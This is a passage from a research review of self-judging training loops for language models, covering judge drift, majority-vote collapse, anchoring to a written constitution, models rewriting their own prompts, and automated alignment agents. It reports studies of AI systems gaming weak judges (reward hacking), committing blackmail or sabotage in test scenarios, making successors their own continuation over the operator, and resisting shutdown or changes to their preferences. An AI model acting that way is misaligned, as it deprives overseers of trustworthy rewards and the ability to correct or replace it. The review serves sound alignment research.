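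The repair worked under favourable conditions. The same model got 20% right as a policy and 93% as a judge because Zhou had stopped the policy from reasoning. In an ordinary self-judging loop, both roles can reason, and the judge will fail on many of the questions the policy fails on. If it tends to make the same mistakes, it will approve the policy's wrong answers. A higher token limit may also explain part of the improvement. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the model that solved problems blind could write 2,048.

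The judge also has to be good enough at the task. On the coding problems, answering first reduced the gap for an eight-billion-parameter judge from 0.378 to 0.227. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637.

Blind solving also prevented exploitation when used as a training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and the pass rate did not inflate. But the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

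Practical experience also suggests that procedure matters more than wording. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes months of running systems that rewrite their own prompts to earn higher scores. Over six rounds of rewriting a judge's scoring rules, the judge's agreement with the reference scores levelled off, and only a constraint on the order of its output helped reliably. In one early case, the optimiser replaced the scoring rules with a placeholder. The software then gave everything a middling score, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. Fixed mechanical checks now take precedence over the judge in Wahi's system.

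### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A training loop can reward agreement instead of using a judge that reads answers. The model attempts each problem many times, and training rewards the attempts that reach its most common final answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did this with 32 attempts per problem in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. On two mathematics datasets, their best results matched those from training with the correct answers. On a third, accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 steps, just as the model's reward for agreement jumped.

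The surest way to earn this reward is to give the same answer to every question. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer each time. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model answered unrelated science questions with the same number, even when its reasoning had reached the correct result. Shafayat and colleagues suggest keeping a small set of questions with known answers as an outside check on when to stop training.

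In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trace such failures to confident mistakes. Suppose 10 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, four give the correct one, and two give other answers. Majority voting rewards the 10 and penalises the four, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. Training makes the wrong answer more common, which makes the next vote more lopsided.

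Tan and colleagues measured how large the reward errors are, how closely rewards follow the model's own confidence, and whether errors mostly favour wrong answers or penalise right ones. They varied each separately in arithmetic experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At the same overall error rate, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward correct ones.

Their remedy, called RLER, trains two copies of the model on different questions and pools the answers from both. An answer earns partial credit when the pool is divided, and training uses fewer of the attempts that the pool makes doubtful. The researchers merge the two copies at the end. They compared the methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

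| Source of the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 25.7% |
| The model as judge of its own answers | 13.4% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% |
| RLER | 37.5% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% |

The self-judging arm lost almost half of the model's original accuracy. RLER came within 1.4 points of training with correct answers, although Zhou's panel of judges from three model families had failed. One likely reason is that Zhou's judges voted on an answer that all of them had seen, while RLER's copies each solved the problem and compared results. Both copies start from the same model, however, so they can make the same mistake, and RLER can then reward it.

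Self-generated rewards can work well. *RLSR* (2025) reports that self-judged training approached the results of formal checking on number puzzles and integration problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) helps explain when to expect this. Each training step combines the effects of many questions. Mistakes on 100 questions add up to about 10 times the effect of one if they push the model in unrelated directions, but 100 times if they all push it the same way.

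On five models, Wilson and colleagues found that majority voting and correct answers pushed the model in the same direction on average, within measurement error. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct labels did not change that direction, but reversing the same share by a single rule based on answer length did. A judge that favors bold answers makes the second kind of error because it applies the same preference to every prompt. Adding more prompts would reduce the noise in its verdicts but would not remove the preference.

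### Why values are harder to audit

The experiments so far mostly depend on questions with a correct answer. For open-ended tasks, researchers sometimes use a stronger judge in place of a correct answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions and had a cheap judge score the answers against lists of criteria. On separate test questions, that judge's score rose to 72%, while the score a stronger judge from another company gave the same answers peaked at 31.2% and then declined. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose. Randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

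Agreement between two judges is weak evidence that a model has improved, though divergence is a useful warning. Zhou's figures for seed 0 imply that Gemma's pass rate rose from about 81% to 93%, while the self-judge's rose from 72% to 92%. An experimenter using Gemma as the outside judge, with no answer key, would have seen two judges from different companies agree that the model had improved, and would not have known that about 80% of its answers were wrong.

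A better judge also can't make up for incomplete criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models checked medical answers from a policy trained against a weaker judge. Of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Yet the frontier models preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong judge on 78.4% of prompts when they judged overall quality without the criteria, even though they preferred the trained model on 85.8% when they applied the criteria.

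About 90% of the weight in these criteria was for things an answer should contain. The trained model's answers became more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that people find it much easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it might go wrong. Written standards for values probably have the same weakness. For example, a model can easily satisfy a rule that rewards warnings about risk by adding a warning to reckless advice.

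Blind solving has no obvious equivalent for values. When a judge works out a sum before seeing the candidate's result, its accuracy limits how often it can be wrong. When it chooses between a gamble and a safe option first, its choice only shows its own preference. Suppose a model gambles 60% of the time, and a copy of it acts as judge by making its own choice first and accepting only answers that match. The judge will accept 60% of the gambles and 40% of the safe choices. If the next model imitates the accepted answers, it will gamble 69% of the time, the same first step as in the idealised loop that rewards a model's own confidence. The procedure that prevented exploitation in mathematics would therefore amplify a preference for gambling.

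Some values do have observable consequences. An experimenter can check whether an agent deleted a file without permission, or whether its code has a known security hole, and can keep those checks out of the loop. For other values, people can label a random sample of answers as meeting or missing the standard, and these labels can replace the answer key in the gap formula. About 400 labels would be enough to estimate the true rate to within five percentage points. The labellers could still find a flawed answer convincing. Zhou cites earlier work in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their human evaluators.

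## Corrections that slow or re-anchor the judge

Making a judge solve a problem before it sees the model's answer helps only when the problem has a correct answer. For a value such as a taste for risk, an experimenter has to change how the judge develops. One way is to slow the judge's changes by freezing it or updating it rarely, which takes little effort but keeps whatever faults the judge started with. Another is to anchor the judge to something the loop can't change, such as human labels or a written standard. This can correct the original faults, but somebody has to supply the labels or the standard.

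### A loop small enough to check completely

Sarr compared most of these options in the miniature loop with 4,096 possible outputs, each of known quality. The policy and the judge were both small neural networks. Before the loop began, Sarr trained the judge until its scores partly matched true quality. The table gives averages over five seeds at the end of training. Judge alignment is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality over all outputs, so 1 means the judge ranks them all correctly.

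| Version of the loop | True quality | Judge alignment | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and policy both change | 1.59 | 0.45 | Nothing extra |
| Frozen judge | 1.61 | 0.72 | Nothing extra |
| Judge updated a tenth as often | 1.91 | 0.67 | Nothing extra |
| The same, plus a small labelled set | 1.98 | 0.72 | True scores for a sample of outputs |
| Average of several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 | Three to five times the judging |
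| Judge periodically reset | 1.77 | 0.72 | A saved copy of the initial judge |
| Constant correction with 10% true labels | 2.21 | 0.99 | True scores throughout training |

In the unmodified loop, quality rose sharply in the first round and then almost stopped improving. By the third round, the policy was producing nearly the same output every time. The judge kept learning from these outputs and became worse at ranking everything else, but its average score for the policy kept rising until the end of the run.

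Freezing the judge preserved its alignment but hardly improved the policy. Slower updates did much better. Sarr tried updating the judge after every 2, 5 and 10 policy updates and reports the best result, from 10, which closed about half the gap between the unmodified loop and the loop with constant correction. Sarr attributes this to the policy having longer to explore before the judge adapts to its habits.

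The small labelled set added a little more, though a gain of 0.07 between averages of five runs could be chance. Sarr thinks the labels helped mainly because the judge was already changing slowly, and a correction is useful only while the policy still produces varied outputs. It may also matter that Sarr sampled the labelled outputs evenly from all 4,096 possibilities, including those the policy no longer produced. Nobody can sample evenly from all possible answers in English, so an experimenter with a real model would have to save answers from the initial model and several others, then pay people to label them.

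The benefit of averaging several judges came mostly from one seed, in which the ordinary loop had got stuck at a much lower quality. Averaging did not raise the best quality the loop could reach. If the ordinary loop reaches roughly 1.75 without that seed, up to half of the slow judge's advantage could also come from avoiding one bad run.

Resetting the judge but not the policy led some runs to explore again and made others unstable. The judge's final alignment equals the frozen judge's to three decimal places, presumably because Sarr measured it just after a reset, so it is weak evidence of the judge's alignment between resets.

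This toy study has a single author and tests one type of network. It shows that a judge and a policy can go wrong together in this way, but not how often or how badly this happens in real models. It also treats quality as something to maximise, whereas the right level of a value such as risk-taking is usually between the extremes.

### How often to refresh a real judge

The closest test on a real model comes from *AudioRSI*, where a seven-billion-parameter model judges its own reasoning about sound recordings. The researchers varied how many training steps passed before the current policy replaced the old judge, then measured accuracy on a benchmark of about 1,000 questions:

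| Steps between judge updates | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 75.6% | 76.1% | 76.0% | 75.1% |

Training on correct answers alone, with no judge of the reasoning, also gave 74.6%, so a judge that changed every 50 steps added nothing. One that changed every 1,000 steps added only half a point, and intervals between these two gave the best results. Sarr's results fit the same pattern, since the judge that changed constantly and the one that never changed both did poorly.

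The evidence is still limited. The researchers trained each version only once, and all the scores fall within 1.5 points of each other, while each score has a margin of error of about 2.6 points from sampling alone. Comparing runs on the same questions reduces this error somewhat, but the ranking could easily change with another seed.

*AudioRSI* also has two safeguards a bare self-judging loop lacks. Its reward weights correctness and the judge's opinion equally, and the policy replaces the old judge only if it is at least as accurate on a batch of training questions. The second safeguard takes little compute and is easy to copy, but it checks only accuracy, so a policy that had become bolder while remaining equally accurate would still have become the next judge.

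*What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) compared a frozen judge with a moving one. Llama 3 8B answered general questions, and the judge wrote a note on what each answer lacked. The frozen judge was the original model, and the moving judge was the model in training. A separate program measured how similar in meaning each note was to its answer, and counted greater similarity as a sign that less was missing. After training, GPT-4o-mini compared 1,000 answers with those of the original model. The model trained with the frozen judge won 52.0% of comparisons, the one trained with the moving judge won 51.3%, and one trained on random choices instead of a judge's won 49.9%.

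None of these differences is statistically significant, and each has a margin of error of about three points. The training barely improved on random choice, so the experiment could not have shown much about which judge was better. It does give a reason to doubt one part of Sarr's account. The frozen judge kept the policy's outputs more varied in Sarr's toy setup, but in Stranges and Yang's experiment a measure of the randomness of the answers fell twice as far with the frozen judge as with the moving one. A judge that never changes may narrow the answers faster because it always pushes them in the same direction.

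### What a frozen judge can still get wrong

A frozen judge can become less accurate as the answers it judges change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift and studies it in judges that monitor deployed chatbots and assistants. These judges can stop agreeing with people when users, policies or typical cases change. After the researchers induced drift, repeatedly revising the judge's prompt restored agreement, but the best timing depended on the model and on how much the revisions cost. In a self-judging loop, each round of training is meant to change the answers being judged.

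In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), a version of the *RLSR* paper, Qwen 2.5 7B learned to solve number puzzles while a frozen copy of itself marked each solution as correct or incorrect. The copy received only the final answer, so the policy couldn't sway it with a persuasive explanation. The judge rejected wrong solutions well at first under all four prompts tested, but under three of them the policy learned during training to get wrong solutions accepted. The most explicit prompt kept working, and training with it gave about the same 20% gain as training with a program that checked the arithmetic.

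In a separate experiment, the model wrote its own integration practice problems, solved them and had a frozen copy of itself mark the solutions. Its score on a qualifying exam for an integration contest rose to 43% and then plateaued. Simonds and colleagues think the plateau came from the judge's limits and suggest updating the judge during training, but they did not try it. The exam has only 20 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

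Another of their results suggests that a judge's own ability doesn't always limit the model it trains. With GPT-4o as the frozen judge, a stronger version of the Qwen model improved from 50% to 67% on the same exam, and it was still improving when the researchers stopped because of the cost. GPT-4o scored 42%. Recognising a correct integral is easier than finding one, so a judge can train a policy to solve problems that the judge can't solve. This advantage probably doesn't extend to values. Deciding whether advice is reckless isn't obviously easier than giving sound advice, and a judge that favours risk is likely to do so both when giving advice and when grading it.

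### Labels that do not come from the judge

If a frozen judge eventually stops being useful and a moving judge drifts, one solution is to update the judge with labels that don't depend on its own scores. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop with three roles. A challenger writes tasks and gets a higher reward when the solver does badly on them. A solver answers the tasks and gets the judge's score as its reward. After each round of training, the judge learns from pairs of answers. The researchers assume in advance which answer in each pair is better, based on how the models produced them.

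In one kind of pair, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver trains to answer well. In the other, the solver answers a task in one attempt and also answers smaller tasks that the challenger has split it into. The challenger combines these partial answers, and the combined answer counts as better than the single-attempt answer.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by asking an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answer in each pair was better. It agreed that the solver beat the challenger in 87.9% of cases in the first round, and agreement fell to about 66% later as the tasks got harder. It agreed that the piece-by-piece answers were better in only 21.1% of cases in the first round, because the solver couldn't yet do the parts. That figure passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%. The solver-over-challenger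 labels presumably kept the judge from being misled early on, when most of the piece-by-piece labels were wrong.

The table shows average scores for a four-billion-parameter model on benchmarks with checkable answers and on open-ended writing and advice:

| | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Judge trained on solver–challenger pairs only | 53.2 | 18.7 |
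| Judge trained on piece-by-piece pairs only | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| Judge trained on both | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The version with a frozen judge kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off, while the one with a moving judge was still improving after ten. The frozen judge nevertheless produced about four-fifths of the total gain on checkable tasks and three-fifths on open-ended ones. Much of that gain may come from the judge's earlier training. It began as an eight-billion-parameter reward model that another team had trained on a large collection of preferences, so it brought outside information into the loop, even though Chu and colleagues describe the method as using no data. They also used benchmark scores to decide when to stop each run, which is another outside check.

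None of the benchmarks measures a value, and the labels would not necessarily protect one. They don't use the judge's scores, but the solver is trained on those scores, so its answers already reflect the judge's preferences. When the next judge learns that the solver's answers are better than the challenger's, it learns those preferences again. Suppose the judge slightly favours bold advice, which makes the solver bolder. The challenger started from the same model but never trained to answer, so it probably stays closer to the original level of caution. The solver–challenger pairs would then teach the next judge to prefer bolder answers. EvoLM's preference for newer answers has the same weakness, and CREAM's comparison with the previous judge can't detect a preference that both judges share.

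### Repeated labels from an outside model

An experimenter can also have an outside model label fresh answers after every round. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested this in *Alignment Tampering* on a policy they had deliberately trained to give better answers when it used the word "AI". A judge that scores only quality will prefer those answers, and training will then spread the word to all of the policy's answers.

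In each iteration, the best policy so far wrote four new answers to each of 2,560 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them. The researchers added these rankings to the earlier ones, trained a new reward model on all of them, and retrained from the initial policy. The share of answers containing the word climbed rapidly toward 100% in the first three iterations, rose more slowly in the fourth, and rose much less in the fifth. But quality, measured by how often the new policy's answers beat the original's, also improved more slowly in the fifth.

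The bias shrank because nearly all the new answers contained the word by then, not because GPT-4.1 noticed it. Both answers in most of the new pairs had the word, so these pairs gave the reward model no reason to prefer it, and they diluted the earlier pairs, in which only the better answer had it. The correction therefore came only after the policies had produced about 30,000 new answers, most of them biased. A developer who deployed the model after the second or third iteration would have released the bias at nearly full strength.

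The loss in quality also results from how the researchers built the policy, since they tied the bias to good answers. If a real model's better answers also tend to be bolder, quality and boldness will be similarly hard to separate, and an outside judge that ranks overall quality would keep rewarding both. To separate them, someone would need to supply poor bold answers and good cautious ones, or ask the outside judge about boldness directly.

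### A written standard as the anchor

A fixed text seems a more durable anchor than any judge, because it can be reused freely and doesn't change between rounds. Anthropic relies on such a text, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe the values the company intends Claude to have. The text isn't entirely independent of the models it governs, though, because its listed authors include "several Claude models".

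The best public evidence of what such a text can do comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in fictional scenarios that tempted them to commit blackmail, sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, all checked by another model, lowered the rate only to 15%.

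Much better results came from training on a small set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude wrote each reply, then reread the conversation with the relevant section of the constitution in view and rewrote the reply to fit it. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour to about 1%, even though the tests, unlike the training, put the AI itself in the dilemma. Without the final rewriting, the rate was 19%, so nearly all the benefit depended on Claude revising its replies with the constitution in view.

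The researchers also tried filtering examples with the preference model they were using at the time to train Claude, and this did even worse than the checked examples that gave 15%. They think the preference model, like Claude itself, was a poor judge of how an AI should act in these situations. Unlike a judge that only selects, a model that rewrites can add answers that were missing from the pool. If a loop has stalled because all its candidates are alike, rewriting is a possible alternative to importing answers from another model.

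The choice of reader mattered too. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to do the rewriting because they knew from tests outside the training process that the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. In a closed loop, the next reader is whichever model the last round produced.

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution mixed with stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one comparison. In another experiment, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the researchers chose reinforcement learning tasks that targeted harmlessness. The result therefore doesn't show that the benefit would survive training that ignores safety, like the coding practice that eroded it in the models Shao and colleagues tested. The models also learned what the documents said without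 fully adopting it. They answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

None of these experiments repeated the process over many rounds, so they can't show whether a constitution holds a value steady. They do show that a text can change behaviour in situations unlike the training examples, which is the harder part of the problem. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, is less optimistic about how often this happens, writing in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found methods that failed to generalise, so the two accounts are compatible. When they trained on scenarios resembling the tests, the test results improved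 but separate audits found no less misbehaviour. An experimenter who measures a correction only on prompts like those used to make it could easily mistake a narrow change for a repaired value.

### The text stays the same, but its reader changes

A model still has to interpret a written principle in each case, and in a self-judging loop that model changes every round. For example, a principle against "reckless" advice doesn't define recklessness, so a judge that has shifted toward favoring bold answers may find fewer of them reckless under the same wording.

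The self-correcting judge from the discussion of convergence shows how much this could matter. That judge favours the risky answer by 2 × (0.4 − *p*), where *p* is the policy's current share of risky answers, and so pulls the policy toward the target of 40%. Suppose the judge now takes its idea of the right level partly from the text and partly from what the policy already does. If *w* is the weight on the text, the judge's idea of the target is 0.4*w* + (1 − *w*)*p*. Suppose too that the judge has a small constant bias *b* toward risky answers. Its preference for the risky answer becomes

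$$2w\,(0.4 - p) + b$$

The policy stops moving when this is zero, at

$$p^* = 0.4 + \frac{b}{2w}$$

With a bias of 0.1 and full weight on the text, the policy settles at gambling 45% of the time. With a quarter of the weight on the text it settles at 60%, and with a tenth it settles at 90%. With no weight on the text, nothing opposes the bias and the policy moves toward gambling every time. The text is the same in every case, but as its weight falls, a bias that does little harm at full weight moves the policy much further.

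The drift would be hard to detect in the early rounds. With a quarter of the weight on the text, a policy that starts at the correct 40% reaches only 46% after three rounds, and an experimenter would need hundreds of test answers to detect that change. The real values of *w* and *b* are unknown for any model, and *w* could fall as the judge changes.

An experimenter can check whether the judge's interpretation of a text has changed by keeping the first judge and having it and the current judge apply the text to the same saved answers. If the two disagree more in each round, the interpretation has changed. The experimenter also needs people to label fresh answers from the current policy, because a judge can keep its verdicts on old cases while misjudging new ones. People then have to decide which interpretation is right, which takes more of their time as the number of rounds grows.

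Reading the judge's explanations takes less work but is less reliable. The criticisms in Constitutional AI were often inaccurate even when the rewritten answers improved. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's newest models are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so a judge's written explanation may leave out some of what produced its verdict.

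## Models that edit themselves or shape a successor

A written standard can't keep a loop stable if each new judge applies it differently. In some loops the model also writes the standard, so the text can change too.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. The six were two of Anthropic's Claude models, two OpenAI models, xAI's Grok-4 and Google's Gemini-3 Pro. Each run began with an empty prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. The model drafted a new prompt, tested it by talking to a copy of itself that used the draft, and then either adopted the draft or declared that it was finished.

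Each model did three runs under each of three instructions. One asked it to create a better version of itself without defining "better", one asked for a happier version, and one set no goal. All three told the model that stopping was acceptable. The 54 runs included 3,727 test conversations.

| Model | Runs in which it declared itself finished | Average number of versions | Drafts rejected | Test conversations per version |
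|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 71.6% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 68.2% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 18.1% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 15.8% | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 43.8% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 3.6% | 2.8 |

The model generally mattered more than the instruction, though the instruction had some effect. Models finished 15 of the 18 runs in which they were given no goal, but only 7 of the 18 in which they were asked to improve. Grok-4 finished none of its three improvement runs and all of its other six.

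Stroganov normally ended runs after 20 versions but let one GPT-4o run continue to 101. Its prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words for most of the run, while about 30% of the distinct words were new in each version. Version 50 kept the eight sections of version 49 and replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded", yet GPT-4o described the change as a significant improvement in empathy and ethics. Grok-4 made smaller edits and described them in equally grand terms. One of its versions differed from the previous one only by adding the phrase "health literacy".

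To find out whether newer versions were better, Stroganov audited 76 comparisons from the improvement runs. In each, the model answered one of its own test questions twice, once under the older prompt and once under the newer one. Using the older prompt, it then judged the two answers in both orders without knowing which was which. If its choice changed with the order, Stroganov recorded no clear winner. The audit left out Gemini-3 Pro, which was no longer available.

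| Model | First version against no prompt: better / worse / no clear winner | Later version against the one before: better / worse / no clear winner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 / 0 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 4 / 3 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 3 / 6 / 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 19 |

Across all models, later versions won nine of 60 comparisons and lost 11. Writing a first prompt helped the Claude models, but no model's later edits clearly improved its prompt by the model's own judgment.

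In the 20 comparisons in the GPT-4o row, the model never picked the same answer in both orders. A judge choosing at random would do so about half the time, so GPT-4o was probably choosing by position. Its prompts may have stopped affecting its answers, as Stroganov concludes, but a better judge might have seen differences that GPT-4o missed. Stroganov acknowledges that, without an outside judge, the audit shows only whether a model can see a difference in its own answers.

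### Stable words and frozen weights

Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in at least five of each model's nine runs, usually from the first version. GPT-4o kept these terms through its 101 versions. No model wrote a prompt that embraced deception, manipulation or harm.

Individual runs were less steady. In 22 of the 54, the model dropped words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier version had contained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The prompt no longer mentioned helpfulness, but the model had still been trained as a helpful assistant.

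The persistence probably comes from that training. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, outside the loop, and each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than the other models' answers. The margins were small, from 0.03 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the same frozen weights write every version, the chain resembles the one that Griffiths and Kalish studied, in which every learner has the same prior. Such a chain tends to return to the prior even if no learner tries to protect it.

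The study also measures the content of the prompts rather than the models' behaviour, and models' descriptions of themselves predict their behaviour poorly. It has only three runs per condition, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

The Claude models were stable largely because they changed little. In six of their 18 runs, they wrote one version and stopped, which was probably sensible because later edits rarely helped in the audit. But a model that stops early may be as likely to keep a bad prompt as a good one, and no run began with a bad prompt. Testing self-correction would require starting some runs with a reckless instruction and counting how often the model removes it.

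The models came closest to correcting themselves when they rejected drafts, but even the careful ones did so on weak evidence. Stroganov searched 631 notes in which models justified their changes or their decision to stop, and found no mention that a difference between two versions might be due to chance.

### What a model would pass on

A model that configures its successor could pass on more than a prompt. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether such a model's choices depend on what it takes "I" to mean. They trained five open-weight models on one of five meanings: the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal it pursues, or its preferences. For each meaning, they used 1,200 short training dialogues about what the model is and when it would cease to exist. They filtered out any statement of a wish, intention or value judgment.

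They then presented the 25 trained variants, along with the untrained models, with hypothetical decisions. In one, the model has developed a more capable successor at the operator's request and will retire once the successor is running, with a backup kept. It must choose how the successor understands itself. The table gives averages over the five models, with 192 answers sampled for each model and variant:

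| What "I" means to the model | The successor is its continuation | The successor is separate and puts the old model's instructions first | The successor is separate and follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

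The variants trained on weights or on the running process, which a new model can't share, stayed close to the untrained models. Those trained on a family, a goal or a set of preferences, which a new model can share, made the successor their continuation nearly half the time. Hao and Ho describe this as acting against the operator's instruction. That is a strong reading, because the scenario says the model is developing the successor at the operator's request but lets the model choose the configuration, and the continuation option doesn't specify whose instructions the successor would follow. It is clear, though, that these variants often passed over the only option that explicitly put the operator in charge, which Christiano's corrigible agent would presumably choose.

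In a second scenario, the model chose the mix of the successor's training data. The data contained six groups of examples, each with a different idea of what "I" means, and the model could keep the groups equal or raise one to half of the total. The variants favored the group that matched their own idea in 67% to 88% of answers. Even the variant that identified with its running process did so 69% of the time, although no successor could be that process.

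The last scenario tested whether the variants would pass on to the successor their belief about "I" or the thing they identified with. For example, a model could give the successor its own preferences or different ones, and could also train the successor to identify with whichever preferences it received. The family, goal and preference variants chose to pass on their own family, goal or preferences in 94% to 98% of answers, and almost never chose to pass on only the belief.

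Two other results suggest that this is a simpler habit of keeping things as they are, although it looks like a drive to continue oneself. The untrained models also passed on their current preferences 98% of the time. Hao and Ho then asked three of the models to configure the successor of an unrelated AI system, so the model's own survival was not involved. Across the family, goal and preference variants of these models, the share that kept the existing family, goal or preferences fell only from about 95% to 87%.

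### Resistance to being changed

Before the successor scenarios, Hao and Ho had asked each model to approve or reject a change that would end one of the five things. In each case, the replacement would do the job equally well. The table gives the share of decisions that rejected the change, averaged over the five models:

| What the change would end | Untrained models | Variant that identifies with it |
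|---|---|---|
| The weights | 53% | 71% |
| The running process | 29% | 62% |
| The model family | 39% | 82% |
| The goal | 69% | 69% |
| The preferences | 97% | 91% |

Hao and Ho report that every variant became more resistant than the untrained models, including increases of 8 points for goals and 24 for preferences. Their per-model results don't show either increase, and the figures instead match a comparison with the other trained variants, which had become more willing to accept such changes. Resistance rose clearly for the other three variants. For preferences, the untrained models already rejected nearly every change, although one of them, gpt-oss-120b, reached a decision in only 12 of 64 answers.

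The 97% figure affects how to interpret stability in a loop, because a model that resists changes to its preferences will seem to have stable values whether those preferences are good or bad. The models were never told that their current preferences contained a mistake, so the scenarios provide no evidence of self-correction. If the models had accepted a change after being told of a mistake, their resistance would have looked more like a sensible default than like attachment to their preferences.

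A model's willingness to be shut down is a poor substitute for that test. The variants that identified with their preferences approved a plan to shut them down and hand their work to an identical system 84% of the time. When the replacement had different preferences and weights, approval fell to 13%. The untrained models approved the two plans 47% and 58% of the time, respectively. An experimenter who tested only the first plan might conclude that the trained variants were easy to correct.

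All of these are stated choices in invented situations, and none of the models had power over a real successor. Hao and Ho used a single random seed and a light form of fine-tuning, with 150 training steps per variant. They did not test whether the effects survive further training. The results show that brief training on identity statements can change what a model says about its successor, but they don't show that the model would act that way during development.

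### Agents that correct another model

AI agents can also correct a different model against a standard that people set. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce one kind of misbehaviour at a time in a small open model. The ten kinds included sycophancy, deception, hallucination and reward hacking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents could see one another's results.

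The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{starting score}}{1 - \text{starting score}}$$

A model that improved from 0.60 to 0.80 had closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined these shares across three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark, 40% on another and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 43% but a geometric mean of zero. Agents therefore couldn't score well by improving only the easiest benchmark.

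According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further tests kept their gains when the researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In conversations with Petri, an automated auditor that invents new situations to draw out misbehaviour, the trained models did better for almost every failure.

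On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while proposals from six human researchers averaged 20%. The comparison favours the agents because each researcher submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

About 74% of the methods trained the target model partly on its own output, as a self-judging loop does. For sycophancy, 98% of methods used answers in which the model had not agreed with a user's mistaken opinion. But fixed rules often labelled the data, and the target model played no part in judging whether its training had worked.

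### What the agents could not reach

The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve, but not the test questions. The rest of the checking was only partly independent of them:

| Part of the check | Who or what controlled it |
|---|---|
| Choice of failures and benchmarks | Human researchers |
| Safety and capability scores | A separate evaluator that returned only summary figures |
| Unseen benchmark | The evaluator, with files that the agents' user account could not open |
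| Approval of each method's code before training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Confirmation of suspected cheating afterwards | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Petri audit | Claude Sonnet 4.6, as both auditor and judge |

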